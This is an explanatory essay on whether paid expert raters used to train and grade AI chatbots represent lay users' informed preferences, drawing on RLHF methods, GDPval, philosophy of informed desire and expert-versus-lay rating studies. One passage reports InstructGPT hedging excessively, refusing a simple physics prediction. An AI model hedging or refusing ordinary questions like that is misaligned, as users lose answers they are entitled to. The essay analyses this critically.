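# Expert raters as a proxy for the informed preferences of lay users

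## Why AI developers hire expert raters, and what the ratings are taken to show

An expert rater is a person with professional training in a field, such as medicine, law or editing, whom an AI developer pays to judge AI outputs in that field. Companies that build chatbots on large language models (programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text) use these judgements to train the next version of a model and to measure how good the present one is. Most people who read the model's answers are lay users, meaning that they have no professional training in the subject of the answer. An expert in one field can be a lay user in another, as when a dermatologist asks a chatbot about a lease.

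Relying on expert raters gives people who will never use an answer a large say in which answers others get. One justification is that the expert picks what the user would pick if the user knew more. That is a factual claim, and it can be wrong in more than one way. These ways are easier to tell apart once it is clear how ratings are collected and used to train the model.

### From a rating to a model's behaviour

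Developers usually train models on human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three-step method that textbooks still teach. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

First, about 40 hired labellers wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to imitate those answers. The labellers then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. Each ranking can be split into pairwise comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two outputs. Four answers make six pairs, and nine make 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is.

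The training rule is short enough to give in full. Suppose the reward model scores two answers r₁ and r₂. The rule converts the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the first:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the labeller prefers the first answer. If the labeller chose the first answer, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller chose the second, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over all pairs, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect.

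In the last step, the language model writes answers to customers' prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much. No person needs to read the answers at this stage, because the reward model scores them in place of the labellers.

Training on ratings had a large effect. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But this training also passes on whatever the ratings contain. Ouyang and colleagues had told their labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that this was partly why the finished model hedged too much. For example, it answered that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

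Also, a comparison shows only that the rater preferred one answer to the others on the screen. As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer need not be correct, since all the answers may be wrong.

A rubric can replace the reward model. It is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a judge uses to score an output. The judge is usually another language model, and the points it gives for each criterion add up to the reward used in reinforcement learning. Lambert reprints a template for science questions that calls for seven to 20 criteria per question. Essential, important and optional criteria earn one to five points, common mistakes lose one or two, and style counts as optional. Whoever writes the rubric decides how to weigh readability against accuracy before any answer exists, while a labeller comparing two answers makes that trade-off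 without stating it.

Specialists write many of the rubrics used to grade AI models' responses. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN on Mercor, which supplies AI developers with professionals. These experts consult others in their field, create a rubric, and use it to grade a model's responses. Physicians also wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of how models handle health conversations.

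### From general contractors to paid specialists

OpenAI hired the InstructGPT labellers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Its screening test measured how well applicants spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups, not what they knew about medicine or law. OpenAI generally told labellers to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, so the method tended to leave out the questions on which professional knowledge matters most.

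By 2025 developers were paying experts to fill that gap. The Romanian report HotNews' *O firmă fondată de 3 studenți care au renunțat la facultate*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, said that Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruiting start-up for mostly technical jobs, had added lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists to a pool of 30,000 contractors. In 2026 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the network at more than 100,000 people, according to the Swedish report Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor advertised $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, compared with an average of $31 for AI trainers in general. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising as much as $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

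Investors have followed, and CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that the company's value doubled in about a year. In NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026), Foody claimed $3 billion in gross annualised revenue and more than 100 customers. Gold cites an analyst at PitchBook, a financial data firm, who estimated that the whole industry was worth at least $17 billion. Most of these numbers come from Mercor itself or from job advertisements, and workers can be paid far less than advertised. Dagens PS mentions data labellers who reported earning about three euros an hour in a trade where jobs were advertised at 26. The figures are good evidence that developers want experts, but they don't show whether users end up with answers they would endorse.

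In PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Foody explains that developers pay so much more for experts because demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He sells that expertise, so his claim needs some support, which Lambert offers. Lambert says that machine-made training data has taken over where models are already more reliable than people, but that humans remain essential at the edge of what models can do and for establishing the right answer. Almost anyone can pick the better of two answers when a model writes badly, but when two answers about a drug interaction are both fluent and one is wrong, a rater without medical training can judge only the fluency. Much of the new work is built around this difference. The experts in Mercor's network write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail,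 and then correct its answer.

*GDPval*, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, is an example of especially careful expert judgement. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a document, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared deliverables without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the graders had to justify their choices in writing.

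In the result that drew attention, graders judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer in the comparison, to be as good as or better than the human professional's. The researchers concluded from this win rate that the best models were approaching industry experts in quality. Newer systems have since replaced all the models compared, but the method still shows that a win rate can reflect more than correctness, since the graders also weighed structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance. GPT-5 lost to the human mainly because of formatting errors, and Claude most often because it failed to follow instructions.

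When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to re-examine a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost to a human, the most common verdict was that the model's deliverable was acceptable but weaker. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts called it unfit for use, including roughly 3% in which they called it catastrophic. In another 23%, they judged that the original grader had been wrong and the model's version was better. Two experts grading the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. All of the graders belonged to the occupation that produces the work, and the researchers did not ask the people such work is made for.

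### Three questions that one rating can answer

Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who trains models through Mercor, uses cases like that of a parent asking whether a child with a fever should see a doctor. An expert who rates the model's reply might be answering any of three questions.

One question for the rater is whether the reply is true, for example whether it gives the right temperature and the right age below which a fever is urgent. Professional training gives the rater an obvious advantage here, and in principle somebody can check the result.

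Expert raters may also judge whether the reply is good professional work. A physician may want it to cover the warning signs, mention the rarer causes and advise seeing a doctor if in doubt, because colleagues would expect this. The profession sets this standard, so it is the authority on whether a reply meets it.

The physician still has to predict what this parent would want. Perhaps a plain instruction for tonight, with two signs to watch for, would serve better than a complete list. It is far from clear that medical training helps with this prediction, though years with patients might.

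Chiao distinguishes between these aims. She told Gold that she wanted the information to be accurate, to be safe, and to make sense to the person using it. A pairwise comparison combines these aims into one choice, which doesn't show which question the rater had in mind. The developer's instructions influence that choice. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, and acknowledged that the labellers might get this wrong because they "are not the users who generated the prompts". They also told the labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. In GDPval, the question is closest to the professional one and includes truthfulness.

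### The proxy claim and a model for testing it

An immediate preference is the choice a person makes between two outputs with the knowledge they already have. An informed preference is the choice the same person would make if they knew the relevant facts about the outputs and their consequences. A parent might at first prefer the warmer of two replies, then change their mind on learning that it gives the wrong age limit. The proxy claim is that an expert's rating matches the lay user's informed preference.

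Developers seldom state outright that expert ratings represent the informed preferences of lay users. Ouyang and colleagues explicitly declined to say that their labellers were the right source of preferences. They did show that reward models trained on one group of labellers predicted the choices of others almost as well, about 70% of the time compared with 72% within the training group. But all the labellers were doing the same paid job under the same kind of instructions, and Lambert still lists as an open question whether data from a professional setting transfers to downstream users.

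A small model helps to pin down what would have to be true. Give each answer a list of qualities, here accuracy and readability, on a scale from 0 to 10. Let a be the true qualities and p the qualities as the user perceives them. Let w_u be the weights that the user places on the qualities, w_e the weights that the expert places on them, and b any systematic distortion in the expert's score. Multiplying each quality by its weight and adding up gives three scores:

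- the user's immediate score, L = w_u·p
- the informed user's score, I = w_u·a
- the expert's score, E = w_e·a + b

Subtracting the user's immediate score from the expert's gives

E − L = w_u·(a − p) + (w_e − w_u)·a + b

The first term on the right is the information gap, the part of the disagreement that would vanish if the user knew the facts. The second is the priority difference, which remains because expert and user weigh the same facts differently. The third is expert bias, a distortion that comes from the expert's training, role or interests. The last two weaken the claim that expert ratings are a proxy for users' informed preferences, but the information gap does not.

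A rater asked "Is this true?" judges only the accuracy entry in a. A rater asked "Is this good professional work?" gives E. A rater asked "What would this user want?" has to set aside w_e and apply w_u, if they take the question to mean the user at their best informed.

Suppose users give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and readability 0.4, while experts give them 0.9 and 0.1. The experts have no bias (b = 0). Users judge readability correctly but cannot judge accuracy, so they perceive every answer's accuracy as a 7. They compare two pairs of answers, A against B and C against D.

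| Answer | True accuracy | Readability | User's immediate score (L) | Informed user's score (I) | Expert's score (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

In the first pair, the user picks B and the expert picks A. When the user learns how accurate each one is, they switch to A, so the expert was a good proxy. In the second pair, the user picks D and the expert picks C. C is only slightly more accurate and much harder to read, so the informed user stays with D, and the expert has overruled a preference that was already sound.

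The ratings alone show the same pattern in both pairs. The user prefers the more readable answer by exactly 2.0 points, and the expert prefers the other one. Disagreement between experts and users therefore cannot show that the proxy claim is false or that users need correcting.

Agreement between the expert and the informed user also proves little. Suppose the expert habitually adds half a point to any answer that recommends seeing a professional, and only D does so. The expert now gives D 7.6 and C 7.5, and so agrees with the informed user by accident. A bias can affect the choice, for better or worse, only if it favours some answers over others, since half a point added to every answer would cancel out.

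The first pair also shows that experts can be reliable proxies for a user's choice without sharing the user's values. Subtracting B's score from A's gives −2.0 for the user and +3.1 for the expert, a difference of 5.1 points. The information gap accounts for 2.4 of these points and the difference in priorities for the other 2.7. Although more than half of the disagreement is about priorities, the proxy claim holds because the facts alone move the user to +0.4, a preference for A.

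Expert ratings are a much less reliable guide to how much better one answer is than to which answer is better. The expert rates A 3.1 points above B, but the informed user rates it only 0.4 points above. This matters because training searches for new answers that score higher, as well as ranking existing ones. A fifth answer with an accuracy of 9.5 and a readability of 1 would get 8.65 from the expert, more than A, but 6.1 from the informed user, less than either A or B. A developer who optimised a model against these experts' ratings would move it towards answers of this kind, even though informed users would agree with the experts that A is better than B.

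This model simplifies real ratings. Qualities may not simply add up, and experts also misjudge facts, which would push E away from w_e·a even without any bias. But the model shows that ordinary rating data leaves out I. To estimate I, researchers have to do more than collect expert and lay ratings, such as telling lay people the facts and letting them choose again. Even then, the model assumes that learning the facts doesn't change a person's weights, and philosophers have long disagreed about that.

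## Philosophical arguments for and against treating experts as informed users

One reason to turn to experts is that ordinary ratings may not express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings developers use to train AI models come from people who had no settled view of the outputs they rated.

Decades of research on surveys and decisions have produced the concepts of non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and the model returned the greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three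 occasions. Another rater gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

A lack of knowledge may explain some of the inconsistency in people's ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a request, some pairs of requests were judged by the researchers to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Someone who knew what boron does in a reactor would probably have recognised that the two requests meant the same thing.

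Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether unstable ratings affect the labels a developer ends up with. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters rated the requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

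The 18.6% figure needs some care because the verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters, and panels that small will sometimes disagree by luck on borderline requests. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent raters voted and 11 when only the inconsistent ones did, but it does not explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Also, a theme can contain both mild and severe requests, so a rater who carefully tells them apart may look inconsistent. The test is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the labels, but much weaker evidence that the excluded raters had no real views or that the stricter labels were more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

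A consistent rater may still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency. A physician who always takes it to mean "clinically complete" would pass too. Unstable lay ratings may give developers a reason to look for other raters, but developers still need a separate argument for choosing experts.

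### Mill's competent judges and Hume's true judges

John Stuart Mill offers one such argument in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He held that pleasures differ in kind as well as in amount, and proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they ought to, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they differ, the majority decides. Mill excludes people who know only one of the two pleasures, because they "only know their own side of the question".

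Mill's reasoning could support expert rating. A pharmacist who can tell which of two fluent replies about a drug interaction is dangerous knows the options better than a lay user who can't, so by this reasoning the pharmacist's preference should count.

But Mill's test has a narrower purpose than justifying the use of expert raters. He uses it to compare pleasures apart from their consequences, while most of the value of a reply about drugs lies in its consequences. His judges have also experienced both of the pleasures they compare. The pharmacist has not recently read the reply as a frightened person who doesn't know what "contraindicated" means, which is one of the experiences to be compared.

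Mill's test is also hard to refute. He admits that many people give up higher pleasures for lower ones as they age, but believes that they have by then lost the capacity for the higher kind. Anyone who prefers the lower pleasures can therefore be disqualified as a judge. A developer would have the same problem if it screened new raters by checking whether they agreed with its existing experts.

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same barrel. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other apart from a slight taste of iron. Bystanders laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong, which shows that both men were right. Hume argues that a true judge combines this delicacy of taste with good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice,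 and he calls the joint verdict of such judges the standard of taste.

The bystanders' information gap was that they didn't know about the key in the barrel, and they changed their opinion of the tasters when they learned of it. Hume believes the same happens with writing, since many people with only a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. A developer could therefore apply his standard as a test by showing lay people what the expert noticed and seeing whether they come to agree.

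Hume also sets two limits that the modern argument for experts often lacks. First, a critic of a speech must take up the position of its intended audience, including their interests and even their prejudices, and loses his authority if he judges it by the habits of his own age and country. Second, some disagreements remain when nobody has made a mistake. Hume suggests that a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that one person prefers a concise style while another enjoys a rich one. He says of such preferences that "there is no standard, by which they can be decided". These are priority differences, as is the choice between a short reply and a full one that raters of AI outputs often face.

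### Brandt, Railton and the person's own informed choice

Mill and Hume give the decision to other people. Several twentieth-century philosophers also held that knowledge improves a preference, but applied this idea to the person whose good is in question. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this line of thought from Mill's test to Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, among others. Such accounts identify a person's good with what she herself would prefer if she knew more about the world and about what her options would be like. Sobel gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Pineapple may be good for him even though he doesn't want it now.

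Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. He described this process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb, 1995). *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses the example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, whom Brandt advises to ask which post he would prefer after going through the process. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt's ideal chooser needs to know only established facts, while Railton's has full information. An expert could plausibly supply the established facts, at least within one field.

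Railton's account in "Facts and Values" (1986) has an extra step that matters a great deal for chatbots. He defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no errors of reasoning. In a passage reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his essays, Railton calls the actual person A and the informed version A+. The extra step is to ask what A+ would want A to want, when A still has all his limitations.

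A fully informed version of a feverish child's parent gets the right result only if she chooses on behalf of the actual parent, who lacks her knowledge. She already knows the temperature limits and the warning signs, so if she were choosing for herself, she would need neither reply and might as well pick the more technical one. In the earlier table, answer C scored 8 for accuracy and 3 for readability, and answer D scored 7 and 8. Suppose that a well-informed reader finds C as easy to read as D and gives both an 8 for readability. With the user's own weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for readability, C then scores 8.0 and D scores 7.4. The actual parent still finds C hard to follow, so for her C is worth only 6.0, which is less than D.

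The proxy claim therefore needs Railton's version of informed preference, in which a person's good is what a fully informed version of them, A+, would want their actual self to want. An expert can fail in the same way as a careless A+, by rewarding the reply the expert would like to read rather than the one the expert would want the lay user to receive.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that it would be unreasonable for a person's informed self to want the person to want something they could not rationally come to want. Whether they could come to want it depends on what the informed self could reliably explain. Applied to expert raters, this restriction would favour choices that a user could come to accept on hearing the reasons. It would give less weight to a choice based on a professional hunch, even if the hunch were correct.

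Philosophers also disagree about why anyone should consult an informed self, and the answer affects what an expert could contribute. David Enoch, as Sobel reports, compared consulting an informed self to checking a watch. We make sure that the battery is charged because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Enoch concluded that improving somebody's desires makes sense only if they, too, track a truth that doesn't depend on them. Sobel gives a simpler reason for informing the person, which is to make her preference about the option as it really is. He compares this to an ice cream tasting in which people clean their palates between samples. The tasting reveals which flavour a person likes best, but it is still her favourite because she likes it best.

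The proxy claim fits Sobel's view, on which an expert can only predict the user's informed preference and is wrong by definition whenever their judgment differs from it. On Enoch's view, an expert could in principle be more accurate than the user's own informed self, just as one watch can be more accurate than another.

### What must hold for the expert to stand in for the user

Brandt and Railton consider the same person with better information, whereas expert rating substitutes a different person. The difference is easy to miss because both replace an uninformed judgement with an informed one. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, holds that the criteria for judging how well someone's life goes must be her own and not alien to her ends. An expert's criteria may be excellent and still fail this condition.

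Experts can stand in for informed users if four conditions hold. One is that the expert knows what the choice depends on. A tax lawyer comparing two explanations of inheritance tax knows whether each is correct. But if the user is deciding whether to tell her brother about the will, the lawyer knows only part of what she needs to know.

The expert's priorities must also be close enough to the user's. How close depends on the options, and the earlier example allows an exact answer. Let w be the weight on accuracy and 1 − w the weight on readability. Answer A had an accuracy of 9 and a readability of 4, and B had 5 and 9, so A's lead over B is

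4w − 5(1 − w) = 9w − 5

An informed person prefers A whenever w is above 5/9, or about 0.56, as both the user's 0.6 and the expert's 0.9 are. For C and D the lead of C is

w − 5(1 − w) = 6w − 5

This is positive only when w is above 5/6 (about 0.83), which is between the user's weight and the expert's. For this purpose, two people share priorities on a given pair if their weights are on the same side of that pair's threshold.

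The better reply can also depend on the user's circumstances. Advice to see a doctor if in doubt suits a parent who lives near a clinic that opens at night. A parent who has no car and lives two hours from the nearest hospital may need a reply that explains how to tell a dangerous fever from an ordinary one. These parents could reasonably choose different replies even if their values were identical, and a rater who sees only the prompt usually cannot tell which parent wrote it.

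Finally, the expert must judge for the user, as A+ does for A. Meeting this condition can partly make up for failing the other two, because an expert with different priorities and a different life could still pick the right reply by working out what the user cares about and how she lives. An expert can be a good proxy either by resembling the user and reporting a personal preference, or by understanding the user and reporting a prediction. Resemblance is hard to arrange when the raters are well-paid specialists and the users are the general public, so using experts as proxies depends mostly on prediction.

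Neither way fully deals with the fact that developers usually train one model on pooled ratings. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users have an accuracy weight of 0.7 and half have 0.9. If they were informed, all of them would choose A over B, but the two halves would disagree about C and D. Even if a panel of experts predicted every user's choice correctly, a model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would have to disappoint one of them.

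### When learning the facts changes the person

So far the user's weights have stayed fixed while her information improved. For Brandt, this would defeat the purpose of cognitive psychotherapy, which is meant to change or remove desires that cannot withstand the facts. Critics of full-information accounts accept that information changes people, but ask whether the changed person can still speak for the original one.

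Rosati (1995) gives the best-known version of this objection. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. But an ideal advisor has to understand every option from the inside, and this may require feelings that the person lacks. In a review of Rosati's argument, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her advisor must empathise with them. If the person herself has little empathy, she may not care what such an advisor wants for her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself craves it.

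Rosati's other objection is that nobody could be such an advisor. Choosing between peach and licorice ice cream leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined indifference also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the advisor would have to be so changeable that no stable personality remained to prefer one of them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concluded that the approach was unworkable, although fifteen years later he defended the reason for informing preferences against Enoch. Velleman objects to Brandt that the same facts may move a person differently depending on how they are presented, such as in a description or a picture, so there may be no single preference that the facts alone would produce.

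These objections affect the three-part model from the previous section, because learning something true and relevant can raise or lower the parent's weight on accuracy. Suppose she hears about a child whose infection went untreated because a reply gave the wrong age limit, and her weight on accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.85. C now scores 7.25 and D scores 7.15, so she switches to C, the expert's choice. If she hears instead that tired parents often stop reading halfway through a dense reply, her weight might fall to 0.5. She would then choose B over A, by 7.0 to 6.5, although she knows that A is more accurate.

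The boundary between an information gap and a priority difference is therefore less firm than it looks in the formula. A defender of experts can argue that anyone who saw enough bad outcomes would come to share the expert's weight of 0.9. On this view, the priority difference is an information gap that takes years to close. A critic can reply that a parent who had been through medical school and ten years in an emergency department would no longer be the person whose choice we wanted to know.

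Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responded to Rosati by counting a person's ideals, including ideals about what kind of person to be, as part of what already motivates her. This suggests a workable rule for ratings. The parent's greater concern for accuracy after hearing the story is part of her informed preference if she would welcome it, but not if she would see it as a passing scare. Only the parent can say which is true, so an expert applying the rule has to ask her or guess.

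How serious these objections are depends on the choice. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, and that Rosati might well accept an account that required only what the person is able to know. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which somebody is free of distress and aware of the available information. An informed preference between two chatbot replies seldom requires more than that. Telling the parent that one reply has the wrong age limit is unlikely to make her a different person. The objections have much more force when a user asks whether to have a risky operation or leave a religious community. Understanding those options properly might change what she wants from life, and experts cannot claim to know what she would choose afterwards just because they know the facts.

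### Knowledge that experts lack

Experts may not know what an option is like to live with. On Sobel's account such facts are central, since the point of informing a person is to show her what the option would really be like. A kidney specialist knows which diet keeps potassium at a safe level, but may not know as well as someone who has followed it for three years what it does to family meals and how hard it is to keep up while travelling.

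Experts may also lack information that a patient would have to supply. Just as the users in the earlier table gave every answer a 7 for accuracy, an expert may rate two diet plans as equally easy to follow when one of them is nearly impossible. Mill asks what could decide whether a pleasure is worth a given pain "except the feelings and judgment of the experienced", and the specialist may not have the relevant experience.

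Not every user has this knowledge. Someone diagnosed last week has never lived with the condition, and may dread it more or less than people who have had it for years. The specialist has at least watched hundreds of patients adjust. The best judge of two replies about that diet might be a long-term patient who has also learned the medicine. If developers took Mill's test literally, they would recruit such patients along with physicians, and would ask the physicians only about the parts they know.

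## Comparisons of expert and lay ratings of health, legal and financial advice

Several research groups have shown the same advice to professionals and lay people and compared their ratings. Usually they take real questions from an online forum or a patient messaging system, have a chatbot answer them, and mix its answers with a professional's without saying which is which. These comparisons show how often the two groups favour the same answers and what they disagree about. As the worked example in the first section showed, the ratings cannot by themselves settle whether experts are a good proxy for the informed preferences of lay users.

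### Faults that professionals notice and lay people may miss

In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two chatbots answer 59 messages that patients had sent to their clinicians. Six clinicians rated the chatbots' replies and the original replies from 1 to 5 for information quality and empathy. Thirty volunteers from a Stanford research registry then rated their satisfaction with the clinicians' replies and with those of the best-rated chatbot version. Average satisfaction was 3.96 for the chatbot's replies and 3.05 for the clinicians'. The clinicians' replies were much shorter, averaging 254 characters against the chatbot's 1,471, and among the clinicians' replies, the volunteers were more satisfied with the longer ones.

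The volunteers were most satisfied with the chatbot's answers about cardiology, whereas the clinicians rated its answers about endocrinology highest for quality and empathy. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that satisfaction does not always follow clinical quality. But the volunteers gave cardiology 4.09 and endocrinology 4.00, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so chance could easily have produced that order. The volunteers also never saw the chatbot versions that the clinicians had marked down, so they could not disagree with the clinicians about which version was best.

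In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer the public, 20 from each of five fields, and put them to ChatGPT-4 in August 2023. Sixty-four patients at a hospital and in nearby practices rated the answers from one to five stars for empathy and for whether they would have helped. Three physicians from the relevant field rated the answers on the same two measures. They also rated correctness and marked any answer that contained potentially harmful advice.

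Sixteen of ChatGPT's 100 answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one physician. Physicians rated these answers lower than the rest for usefulness (3.93 against 4.59) and correctness (3.84 against 4.62), but patients did not. Armbruster and colleagues concluded that patients cannot recognise such dangers without help. Doing so often required specialised knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

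The researchers never asked the patients about harm, but a patient who had noticed a danger would probably not have said that the answer would have helped. Each answer had about 20 patient ratings on average, so a large drop in usefulness would probably have been visible. The physicians' flags are the weaker part of the evidence, because for 15 of the 16 answers only one of the three specialists saw any harm. The physician who flagged an answer was also one of the three who rated it, which accounts for some of the drop in the physicians' scores.

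The patients missed something only if the lone physician was right, and in that case two specialists missed it too. Some of the flags concerned overtreatment, and how much that matters depends partly on how a patient feels about unnecessary tests. The 16 answers therefore probably include both information gaps and differences in priorities, in unknown proportions.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) evaluated replies about the use of phones, accounts or tracking devices to stalk or control somebody. Experts judged whether replies from four models were perfect or imperfect, and other participants rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. The participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the replies experts judged perfect and those they judged imperfect.

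Participants also agreed poorly with one another. Noisy ratings can hide a real difference, although these ratings did differ clearly between models. The rating questions matter too, because a clear instruction that leaves out a necessary step may be easier to follow than a complete one. A participant who rates it highly for ease may still have noticed the missing step.

### Three chatbots, five physicians and ten lay raters

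Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, compared chatbots with one another instead of with a doctor. They sampled 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, and had ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each one. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Some of the average scores are shown below. For potential harm, a lower score is better.

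| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Potential harm (physicians) | Actionability (lay) | Ease of understanding (lay) | Trustworthiness (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 4.36 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 2.03 | 3.87 | 4.03 | 3.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 2.04 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.83 |

Afolabi and colleagues report that the physicians distinguished clearly between the models and the lay raters hardly did, but also that the two groups were generally aligned. The average scores only partly support each claim. Lay ratings of trustworthiness differed by only 0.15 points between the highest- and lowest-rated models. But lay ratings of actionability (whether the advice gave clear steps to take) had a range of 0.71 points, wider than the 0.54-point range of the physicians' accuracy ratings, and put the models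 in the same order as the physicians did.

The lay raters ranked the chatbots in the reverse order for ease of understanding. They found Gemini's answers the easiest and ChatGPT's the hardest, although the physicians rated ChatGPT's the most accurate and complete. Across the 30 questions that ChatGPT answered, the lay raters also tended to find an answer harder to understand when the physicians judged it more accurate or complete. Ease of understanding had a correlation of −0.37 with accuracy and −0.38 with completeness.

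These correlations should be read with caution. There were 30 questions per model and 45 correlations, of which about two would look significant by chance, and eight did. The correlations also compare answers to different questions. A complicated case may need a careful answer that is hard to read, while a simple one may allow a short answer that omits something. This could produce the negative correlation even if, for any single question, the more accurate of two answers were just as readable as the other. Another correlation for ChatGPT was positive, as answers that physicians found more logically consistent tended to be easier for lay people to understand (0.41).

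Weak correlations are hard to interpret here as well, because both panels' average ratings had a reliability of about 0.5, where 1 means no noise. Two sets of scores with that much noise can hardly correlate above about 0.5, even if the opinions behind them match perfectly. Of the three models, only Gemini's answers showed a correlation between physicians' accuracy scores and lay trust close to that limit, at 0.47. This suggests that lay people sometimes detect accuracy quite well.

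The raters were also a narrow group. The lay people were about 25 years old on average, and all had attended or were attending university. The physicians were mostly junior, from fields such as radiology and dermatology, and some rated answers outside their specialty because the questions came from all over medicine.

### Answers that both groups preferred

Experts and lay raters agreed most clearly when they compared chatbot answers with answers that professionals had posted on public forums. In the German study, patients gave ChatGPT 1.48 stars more than the website's specialists for empathy, and physicians gave it 1.42 more. Patients who preferred ChatGPT were also choosing the answers that physicians thought were better, since the physicians rated its answers as more correct (4.51 against 3.55) and found harmful advice in them less often than in the specialists' answers.

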